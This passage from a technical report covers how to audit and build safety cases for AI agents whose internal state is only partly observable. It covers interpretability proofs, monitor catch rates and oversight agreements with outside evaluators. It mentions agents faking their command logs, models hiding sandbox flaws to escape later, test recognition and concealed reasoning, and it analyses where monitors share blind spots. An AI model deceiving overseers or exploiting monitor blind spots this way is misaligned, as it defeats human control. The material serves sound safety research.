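Current tools often leave out too much for this to work. If the activations are scaled to a total variance of 1, a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.8 leaves a root-mean-square remainder of $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. Three times that is 1.34, which exceeds the margin, so the certificate fails. The FVE would have to exceed about 0.89 for a remainder of typical size to pass.

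Even then, the FVE is an average, and the certificate needs a worst-case bound. Suppose a tool rebuilds 99 out of 100 activations perfectly and leaves a remainder of length 1 in the other. Its FVE is 0.99, but the margin for that one activation could change by 3. With these numbers, the share of activations with a remainder of $1/3$ or more is at most $9(1 - \text{FVE})$. An FVE of 0.99 therefore guarantees the refusal for at least 91% of activations like those in the test data, but it gives no guarantee for new kinds of input.

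Developers can partly avoid this problem by measuring the remainder each time the model runs. They can't interpret it, but they can compute its exact length from $h$ and $\hat h$ and stop the model whenever three times that length reaches the margin. This causes a false alarm whenever a remainder that long happens to be harmless.

Finding a usable value of $L$ is harder. If researchers bound each layer separately, the bounds multiply. Twenty layers that could each stretch a change by a factor of 1.5 give $L = 1.5^{20}$, or about 3,325, and the remainder would then have to be shorter than 0.0003. The network may never stretch a change nearly that much, because successive layers often stretch different directions most. But a proof can use this only if someone shows that it is true of that network, which requires some understanding of how its layers interact.

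### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much understanding a model's internals helps in proving how accurate it is. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check every one, so the researchers could compare the accuracy they proved with the true accuracy, which averaged 99.92%.

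Each certificate proves a lower bound on a model's average accuracy. It consists of a program that computes the bound from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, the bound never exceeds the true accuracy. The researchers measured a proof's length by how much computation the program does. A program that always returns 0 makes for a short proof but a useless bound. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is then very long.

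To find something in between, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to into the output. The path that bypasses the head hardly matters. This account allows two shortcuts:

- The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies. If the model is right when all the distractors are the same number, for each distractor in an input, it is also right when they are mixed. The proof therefore needs to check only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other.
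- Attention depends mainly on a number's size and very little on the last number in the input. The proof can therefore group all sufficiently small distractors together and assume the worst of them.

Wherever the explanation is silent, the proof assumes whatever values would hurt the model most.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
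| Check inputs with at most one other number | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Group small distractors as well | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The 95.3% proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and loses less than five percentage points.

Interval analysis failed because it bounded two related quantities separately, which gave too loose a result. The correction in the last two rows addresses this problem. Gross and colleagues knew which terms depended mainly on a shared variable, so they moved the shared part from one term into the other before taking the minimum. This doubled the accuracy they could prove without making the proof noticeably longer.

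A mistaken explanation loosens the bound but can't produce a false certificate here, because the mathematical argument holds for any weights. This is a large advantage over a description from a natural language autoencoder, which can be false without any sign of error. Since mistakes loosen the bound, researchers can also use it to grade the explanation. In these models, a single direction representing the size of a number almost entirely determines attention, and the bounds were generally tighter for models in which that direction was more dominant. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a test for any explanation of a network's mechanism, and cites further work on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

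Even small unexplained parts of a model can greatly weaken the accuracy bound that researchers are able to prove. Gross and colleagues studied a model whose attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. When they kept only the main direction of the product, the error was small. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, and the accuracy bound became worthless. For one simplification of the path that bypasses the attention head, they could prove an accuracy of 63.3% with a careful limit on what the simplification left out, but only 0.0003% with a cruder limit.

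They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, the problem would probably be worse in deeper networks. Their own models had one layer and no feed-forward networks, although they repeated the method on another 604 models with inputs of different lengths. The task's correct answer is also easy to write down, whereas many safety properties have no formal specification.

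### Estimates instead of worst cases

Worst-case reasoning is demanding because it treats unlikely coincidences as if they were certain. Suppose a proof leaves 100 errors, each either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total has size 1. If their signs are independent, the total is typically about 0.1 in size. A proof has to allow for 1 unless someone rules it out, while a less strict method could use 0.1 until someone finds a reason why the errors would have the same sign.

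In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to turn this habit of thought into formal rules. The work came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit behind the diamond example. A machine can check such a heuristic argument, as it can a proof, but the conclusion is uncertain and a later argument can overturn it. Gross and colleagues, whose project ARC funded, suggest heuristic guarantees as a way around their problem with accumulating errors.

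ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the potential gain with a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, each of which has a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating this by running the model would take about $10^{18}$ runs, while estimating the three probabilities separately would take about three million.

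But if a single hidden trigger makes all three conditions true at once, the real probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. A heuristic estimate is only as good as the arguments behind it, so it can't support as strong a certificate as a proof can.

In this approach, as ARC imagines it, an algorithm reads an explanation written in a formal language and produces an estimate, so the explanation need not use human concepts. It could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A concept that nobody could learn would not be an obstacle in itself, provided the explanation captured its effects. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) acknowledges that formal verification has the same advantage. However, a short heuristic argument may exist where no short proof does.

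### Familiar outputs from unfamiliar mechanisms

An explanation of a model's normal behaviour could also help flag individual inputs. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* calls an input a mechanistic anomaly if the model does well on it, but for a different reason than usual. In the diamond example, the video looks the same before and after a well-disguised theft, so any sign that the cause has changed would have to come from inside the system that predicts the video.

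*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes how a test might work. Researchers first find features $\varphi_1, \ldots, \varphi_m$ that explain why a network $N$ earns a high average reward on ordinary inputs. For a new input $x^*$, an estimator $G$ then predicts the reward $R$ using only that explanation:

$$G\bigl(R(x^*, N(x^*)) \mid \varphi_1, \ldots, \varphi_m\bigr).$$

Suppose the actual reward is 0.95. If the estimate is close to 0.95, the usual explanation accounts for the result. If the estimate is only 0.1, something outside that explanation must have produced the reward, and the system raises an alarm without anyone having to identify the cause.

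The alarm doesn't show whether the unfamiliar mechanism is dangerous. A model may use a new mechanism to do well on a legitimate but new kind of task, so operators could face many false alarms. The alarm could also miss a harmful mechanism that was already active on the ordinary inputs, because that mechanism would be part of the "normal" explanation.

Researchers also need to tell where one mechanism ends and another begins. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), dictionary methods such as SAEs identify which features are active, but not which mechanisms are, because the network's weights implement the mechanisms. The review suggests that once researchers can separate mechanisms, anomaly detection may not need a deep description of each one.

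Two mechanisms may also differ in ways that no efficient procedure can detect. A partial analogy is Fermat's test for whether $n$ is prime, which picks a number $a$ and checks whether $n$ divides $a^n - a$. Every prime passes, but so do some numbers that aren't prime. For example, $561 = 3 \times 11 \times 17$ passes for every choice of $a$ because of its particular factors, so someone who had only this test could not tell it from a prime. Mathematicians eventually found fast tests that can, but a developer might not find one for a mechanism inside a neural network.

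### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around a more concrete goal, which is to estimate a network's average output at least as well as someone could by running it on random inputs. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that this is always possible. For a network $M$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, an estimator $G$ that has a suitable explanation should achieve

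$$(G - \mathbb{E}[M])^2 \le \varepsilon^2\, \text{Var}[M]$$

in roughly the time it takes to run the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. With a tolerance of 0.01, that is 10,000 runs. An explanation could meet this simple version by just containing the answer, so ARC's full statement asks for estimates that are accurate on average across many randomly chosen variants of the question.

ARC also requires the estimator to reason from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose the estimator's explanation suggests only that the average output is 0, and it then runs the network on 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Random sampling would give an estimate of about 1. ARC's estimator should answer $100/2^n$, because it has no structural reason to expect 1 on the other inputs. This is a strange way to treat an ordinary program, but it makes sense for a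 model that might behave well only when it detects a test.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, reports success on a simple kind of network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) with random weights. An MLP is a stack of feed-forward layers. If the input to a single ReLU follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the ReLU's average output can be calculated as $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40, without running the network. In a wide layer, the sum of many such outputs is close to another bell curve, so the calculation can continue through the network. ARC's algorithm also tracks the main ways the true distributions differ from a bell curve.

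On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of ARC's algorithm beat random sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, although they often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code. The results for rare events matter more for safety. $N$ random samples reveal very little about an event whose probability is far below $1/N$. With similar computation, ARC's algorithm sometimes came within 30% of the right answer for probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$.

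However, a network with random weights hasn't learned anything. Training creates specific departures from the bell curve that can matter a great deal, and the algorithm would need advice about which of them to track. In June 2026 Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, described how the organisation hopes to get this advice. It would detect structure as the model acquires it during training, and pass that structure to an estimator. The estimator would estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and developers would train the model to reduce that probability.

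ARC has so far reported some progress on trained networks with two layers. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on an earlier ARC project, reports that methods that use a model's internals estimate the probability of rare outputs better than naive sampling does. But the team then moved to randomly initialised networks because they are simpler. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, that also uses random networks.

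Even a perfect estimate would depend on the detector that classifies outputs as catastrophic. ARC accepts that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, and treats this as a separate problem.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he writes that the research depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a trained network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this "less than 50-50" odds. He puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI overtakes its work at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. As an example of the current gap, he says that nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6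 works to predict how often it will solve simple, randomly generated maths problems, so they have to run it and count.

### Limiting what unlogged state can do

In an agent, the undescribed state is often text or memory missing from the log. An auditor who can't recover it may still be able to put an upper limit on how much it could have influenced the agent's actions.

Let $T$ be the log, $S$ the unlogged state and $A$ the agent's next action. The influence of $S$ can be measured as the number of bits it would add to a prediction of $A$ by someone who already had the log. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, has two upper limits:

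$$I(S; A \mid T) \le \min\bigl(H(S \mid T),\; \log_2 |\mathcal{A}|\bigr).$$

$H(S \mid T)$ is the uncertainty about the unlogged state that remains after reading the log, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions available. A missing note of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, could hold up to about 15,600 bits. If the agent has only four available actions, the note can contribute at most 2 bits to its choice. If the note reaches the agent only through a component that passes on one of eight labels, it can contribute at most 3 bits, however many actions there are.

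*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses this reasoning to limit leaks. A deterministic program with $n$ possible outputs can reveal at most $\log_2 n$ bits, and filtering its output cannot increase that amount. A language model's possible outputs are too varied to list, so the paper proposes putting a filter between the model and the outside world and counting what can get through.

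A missing passage of reasoning may also contain less information than its length suggests. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), which is about shortening an agent's context, proves that a block of reasoning can add no more information about the final answer than the block's own uncertainty given the text before it. For example, if a passage has 20 tokens, each predictable enough to carry only 0.05 bits, the passage can add at most 1 bit.

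These limits aren't enough on their own to establish that behaviour is safe, because 1 bit is enough to choose between deleting a database and leaving it alone. They are enough when the log determines the state, which makes the influence zero, or when every available action is acceptable. Even a tiny influence can be unsafe, because mutual information is an average. A hidden trigger that occurs once in 10,000 runs and always causes a deletion contributes only about 0.0015 bits.

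### Replaying an agent with its state changed

Capacity gives an upper limit on the influence of unlogged state, and replay can give a lower limit. Researchers rerun the agent with the same log but remove or alter the unlogged state, then compare its actions. Suppose an agent deletes a file in 60% of runs when it has a hidden note and in 40% when it doesn't. If a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the note, the agent's action provides about 0.03 bits of information about the coin flip, so the note's influence in that experiment is at least 0.03 bits.

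Finding no difference is much weaker evidence. The shop assistant's hidden instruction about refunds, for example, would make no difference in replays of conversations about delivery times.

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, used interventions to test whether the memories, plans and constraints that agents display control what they do. An agent scored well if its action changed when the decisive information changed and stayed the same when only irrelevant cues changed. The scoring system fixed the correct action in advance, and the agent did not see it. Across 57,816 scored records, agents with structured state did better than controls whose behaviour was highly random. The main test offered a fixed list of actions, so it is less informative about agents that can write and run any command.

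A comparison of this kind works best if an unchanged replay reproduces the original run exactly. *AUDITA* (2026) achieved bit-for-bit replay with open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters by fixing the random seed, always taking the top-scoring token and running the replay serially so that rounding errors were the same each time. The agents worked in a simulated facility on servers that the researchers controlled.

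Outside auditors rarely have that control. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that commercial providers hide the cached state on their servers, so a customer who rolls an agent back to an earlier point can't directly check that the cache was rolled back too. The paper proposes recording every transfer of state, such as when an agent condenses its context or consolidates its memory, but has tested this only on controlled runs with planted faults. These records also contain users' data, so someone has to decide who may read them and how long to keep them. Replaying an incident later also requires the developer to keep the model. OpenAI had deactivated its model by the time investigators examined the attack on Hugging Face.

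## What can an audit or safety case claim when part of the system was not inspected?

Bounds and replays cover only parts of a system, so a developer who wants to deploy it has to combine them with test results, monitoring and some assumptions. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases for this purpose. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that uses evidence and organised reasoning to show why a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a similar definition, which requires a defensible argument that the system is acceptably safe. Anthropic's sketches of possible safety cases adopt a definition from UK AISI that also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid".

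A safety case usually relies on an unproven premise about any state that was not inspected. Its argument can be valid, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises, even if that premise is false.

Suppose a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent keeps notes between tasks, and the auditors never saw them. The company's argument has three premises:

- In 10,000 test runs, a monitor raised no alarm about an unauthorised payment.
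- The monitor catches 80% of unauthorised payments.
- The agent behaves the same way in use as it did in the tests.

The auditors can support the first premise with records and the second with experiments. The third depends partly on the notes. If a note wrongly marks a supplier's new bank account as confirmed, the agent may pay a thief. The tests would not reveal this error, because an agent without that note would have produced the same results. The auditors' readings therefore fail the sufficiency condition for this property.

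The company can still make a narrower case by claiming only that the agent is safe when it starts each task without notes, and deleting its notes after every task. It could also have a separate program block payments to any account that a person hasn't approved. The agent then can't pay an unapproved account whatever its notes contain, though it could still overpay an approved supplier. If the company does neither, it should list the third premise as an assumption, so that whoever approves the agent knows they are accepting it.

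Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system will be safe in the real world. Ideally, it would like a safety case to set an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. Test results can provide such a limit, but only for failures that the monitor can detect.

### What 10,000 runs without an alarm establish

Let $p$ be the share of runs in which the agent fails, and $r$ the monitor's catch rate. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no alarm in $n$ runs is at most

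$$(1 - rp)^n \approx e^{-nrp}.$$

The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%. Since $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05,

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{nr} = \frac{3}{10{,}000 \times 0.8} = 0.000375.$$

This is 0.0375%, or about one run in 2,700. If the true failure rate were higher, the company would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the tests without an alarm.

The bound depends heavily on the catch rate:

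| Catch rate for a type of failure | Upper bound on its frequency |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 80% | 0.0375% |
| 10% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% |
| 0% | none |

In the last row, the monitor would raise no alert even if the agent failed in every run, so the tests give no information about that type of failure.

An average catch rate can hide this problem. Suppose the monitor catches every payment to a wrong account but never detects an inflated amount. If the company tests it on 80 wrong-account payments and 20 inflated amounts, its catch rate is 80%. But the 10,000 runs put an upper bound only on the rate of wrong-account payments, at 0.03%. The bound of 0.0375% for all failures is correct only if real failures occur in the same 80:20 mix, and the company cannot learn the mix from a monitor that misses one type.

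The calculation also assumes independent runs. If the company ran 100 scenarios 100 times each, and both the failure and the monitor's response depend only on the scenario, the company has only 100 independent observations. The upper bound is then about 3.7%.

Even a correct bound may be too weak for the intended use. A failure rate of 0.0375% would mean 375 unauthorised payments in a million. To limit the expected number to one in a million, the company would need about 3.75 million runs without an alarm.

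### Failures that testers can describe

The usual way to measure a catch rate is to plant failures and count how many the monitor detects. If it detects 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, but the true figure for failures of that kind could plausibly be as low as 68%. Using 68% raises the bound on the failure rate to about 0.044%. Each of the two estimates has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%, not 95%.

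More planted failures would reduce this uncertainty, but testers can plant only failures that they can describe. Let $q$ be the share of real failures that are of a kind nobody thought to plant. The overall catch rate is

$$r = (1 - q)\,r_{\text{planted}} + q\,r_{\text{other}}.$$

If $r_{\text{planted}}$ is 80% and half of all real failures are unlike the planted ones, the overall catch rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Planting more failures of the same kinds does not reveal $q$ or $r_{\text{other}}$.

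OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports novel failures of this sort, which appeared during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks and which the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. Testers can now plant those failures too, but OpenAI learned about them by using the model, and a catch rate from the earlier tests would not have covered them.

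Planted failures may also be easier to detect than real ones. When OpenAI hid maths problems in Astra's coding jobs, for example, the monitor was looking for irrelevant maths. A safety case that cites a catch rate should therefore describe what the testers planted and what they told the monitor.

### Internal evidence in developers' own audits

Internal evidence is easiest to use when it leads to something people can check by other means. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLA descriptions mentioned Russian when the conversations were in English, which led researchers to faulty training data. The researchers could inspect the data directly, so their conclusion didn't depend on whether the descriptions were true.

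The same audit's evidence about whether the model suspected it was being tested is harder to use. Nobody knows how often the NLA detects this suspicion when it is present, so a safety case can cite the descriptions that mention it but can't treat the others as evidence that it was absent.

Catch rates also go out of date. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports how well monitors detect several known behaviours. Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a safety case for Astra can't simply reuse Sol's figures.

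OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in older safety-critical industries, because new kinds of complexity appear each time models become more capable.

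Several of OpenAI's guidelines concern what a developer can observe. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company recommends live monitoring with high recall (catch rate) and a system that alerts staff and can pause a run automatically. It also recommends that developers keep agents' transcripts in storage that doesn't allow later edits, track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition at which a run can't proceed. It advises against showing automated graders the chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach models to hide their reasoning from monitors.

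The guidelines cover only training with reinforcement learning. A developer who followed all of them would still need evidence about how the model behaves once employees or customers use it.

*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog commentary, notes that the guidelines also call for written dissents, approval by senior leaders and a check that the list of remaining risks is complete. It supports the guidelines but expresses concern about relying on a list of risks. Reviewers can check whether a document addresses every listed risk but not whether the list is complete, which is the same difficulty as with planted failures. The commentary also proposes counting attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would give a safety case more data, because attempts may be much more common than successes.

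OpenAI has started to use safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). The company now monitors its frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings, including all internal settings where models use tools. A safety case can't cite the absence of alarms as evidence of safety in the settings that aren't monitored.

### What outside evaluators may inspect

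An outside evaluator can test a developer's premises, but only with the necessary access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary that quotes the announcements, reports that the assessors can receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, depending on the assessment. They can also talk to OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

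Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions or safeguards.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers actively try to provoke misbehaviour, do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

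The strength of the evidence for the third claim depends on the fourth. If Apollo finds no sign of subversion in OpenAI's internal records, that is strong evidence if subversive reasoning would have been visible, and very weak evidence otherwise. The fourth claim is the hardest to test, because Apollo can measure detection only on examples that it or OpenAI can produce or has already found.

Readers of Apollo's two public reports will see less than Apollo does. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Readers may therefore have to take some premises on trust. Apollo can explain how a redaction or a refusal to confirm something limits its conclusions,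 and each report will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

The commentary welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-level access. The shortfall matters because an evaluator who sees only selected models and data has to trust the selection. On METR's first visits after the Hugging Face incident, the transcripts OpenAI selected covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

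OpenAI has also proposed making observability a condition for building more capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a plan under which companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI finds that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. The plan leaves open who would enforce this. It would measure capability largely by how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

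### Declaring what an audit covered

A standard format for declaring coverage would make gaps easier to spot. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, propose one called Verification Coverage. It applies to a particular deployment, such as one hospital's use of a diagnostic tool, because a model that is reliable at one task may fail at a similar one. It has six components:

| Component | Evidence required |
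|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Share of real queries that fall within the authorised use |
| Verifier strength | A check on each output, and data on whether evaluators stay accurate as the model approaches their own ability |
| Monitoring maturity | A statistically valid plan for detecting failures and changes after release |
| Accountability clarity | A named party responsible for the deployment |
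| Contestability | A way for affected people to get reasons and appeal, with response times and outcomes |
| Revocation readiness | Conditions, set in advance, for restricting or withdrawing the system, and a named person who decides |

Each component $v_i$ scores 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise. The overall result for a deployment $d$ is the lowest score:

$$\text{VC}_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d).$$

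A deployment with five of six components in place would average 0.83 but score 0, and should not go ahead. This scoring rule prevents a developer from making up for a missing monitoring plan with excellent test results. A score of 1 only allows an institution to consider the deployment.

Konrad and colleagues accept that internal inspection provides useful evidence but call making it the deciding condition for deployment a fallacy. They argue that inspection is unnecessary when someone can check the outputs independently, and insufficient when nobody monitors the system or can withdraw it. Hospitals authorise surgeons based on training, exams, results and the threat of losing their licence, without a theory of how surgeons think. The paper also cites a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazards from a model's internal representations and addressing them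 in its outputs.

The clinical result is a good reason not to assume that finding a problem inside a model is enough to fix it. It is a weaker argument against using internal evidence in a safety case, because an auditor who detects a hazard can withhold approval without knowing how to correct the model. The comparison with surgeons is also limited, because a model's hidden fault is present in every copy, whereas a surgeon's affects only that surgeon's patients.

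Konrad and colleagues also concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective, and that it is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. Yet no component of their standard records how much of a model's internal state anyone inspected. The closest component is verifier strength, on which a deployment scores 0 if its field has no plausible way to check outputs. The standard's rule then forbids autonomous use for consequential decisions, though the system could still advise an accountable person. Applied consistently, the rule would also forbid autonomous use when an undetected deceptive objective could cause serious harm and no available tool can reliably detect one.

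The standard would be demanding in practice. Konrad and colleagues rate existing rules in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each component, and each area has at least one low rating. In medicine, the weak point is monitoring. Documents for only 62 of 692 AI devices (9%) approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included a prospective study of performance after release. The ratings are illustrative, and an individual hospital could do better than the law requires.

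Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, address a narrower problem, which is whether anyone can reconstruct what an agent did and determine whether it broke a rule. They audit actions that matter to a policy, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals, and "not every latent model state". They require five things of the record:

- Action recoverability means that the record shows what the agent did in enough detail to reconstruct it. A log that notes a database query without its contents falls short.
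- Lifecycle coverage means that the record includes the context, such as blocked attempts, retries and handovers to other agents.
- Policy checkability means that an auditor can determine mechanically from the record whether the agent complied with a rule.
- Responsibility attribution means that an auditor can trace an action back through the tools, agents and people involved.
- Evidence integrity means that nobody can alter the record without detection.

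A simple proposition in the paper shows that one missing field can make it impossible to check compliance with a rule from a log. Suppose a rule requires a user's approval before an agent sends customer data. If the log has no field for approvals, an approved email and an unapproved one leave the same record, so nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied. Logging more emails in the same format wouldn't help. This is the same sufficiency condition as before, with the log as the sensor and compliance as the property.

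An event's absence from a log is ambiguous for a similar reason. If the log contains no retry, either the agent didn't retry or the logging software doesn't record retries. Nian and colleagues suggest that agents may need explicit markers at the start and end of each phase of work, though they treat the measurement problem as unsolved.

One proposed scale for evidence integrity runs from 0, where anyone can edit the log unnoticed, to 3, where digital signatures let outsiders verify it without trusting the original system. Even a signed log can contain false entries. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents faked the recorded results of their own commands, and a signature added afterwards would have shown only that nobody had changed those results since signing.

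Better records need not slow agents down much. In one test, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But even a record that meets all five requirements describes only what an agent has already done. Internal states that the record leaves out can affect whether the agent complies next time.

### Combining imperfect sensors

Several limited sensors can together support a claim that none of them supports alone. In the three-bit example, suppose one sensor reads only $a$, another reads only $b$, and the system fails exactly when $a$ and $b$ differ. Neither reading alone shows whether the system is safe, but the two together always do.

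Combining sensors also helps when each one misses failures at random. If three monitors each catch 80% of failures and miss them independently, all three miss only

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8%. OpenAI uses a version of this argument in *Managing frontier AI risk*, where it describes several layers of protection, including sandboxing and monitoring, that reduce its dependence on any one of them. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls after deployment. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone was not enough to contain highly capable models.

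Shared blind spots weaken the argument. Suppose the three monitors still catch 80% of failures each, but 5% of failures are invisible to all of them. Each monitor then catches about 84% of the visible failures. Together, the three miss about 5.4% of all failures, nearly seven times as many as before. Adding more monitors with the same blind spot cannot bring this below 5%.

Comparing the monitors' results won't necessarily reveal failures that neither can detect. Suppose one monitor finds 80 failures, another finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The second monitor found 60% of the first one's failures, so if it caught 60% of all failures, there were 100 in total. Together the monitors found 92, which leaves about eight undetected. This method is useful because nobody has to plant failures to test the monitors. But if there were another 100 failures that neither monitor could detect, both lists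 would be unchanged and the estimate would still be 100.

AI monitors may fail together for several reasons. Probes and SAEs at the same layer both miss information stored elsewhere in the model. Developers may tune all their monitors on the same set of planted failures. A monitor built from the same model as the agent may accept the same bad argument.

Konrad and colleagues warn that a model that recognises tests can compromise empirical tests and checks that rely on human judgement at once. They recommend making independent experts responsible for the failures each is competent to detect, and reporting the experts' disagreements instead of averaging them. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models attack its sandboxes, which is a demanding test if the models attack as well as they can. But a model with the goal of escaping later might not report a flaw it finds, and the sandbox would then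 appear secure to OpenAI.

Anyone who multiplies sensors' miss rates in a safety case has to show that the sensors fail for different reasons. For known failures, testers can estimate this by checking whether the failures one sensor misses are also harder for the others to detect. For failures that nobody has described, the evidence has to come from how the sensors work. For example, a program that blocks payments to unapproved accounts doesn't depend on the model's activations or written reasoning, so it can still work when every monitor that reads them has failed.
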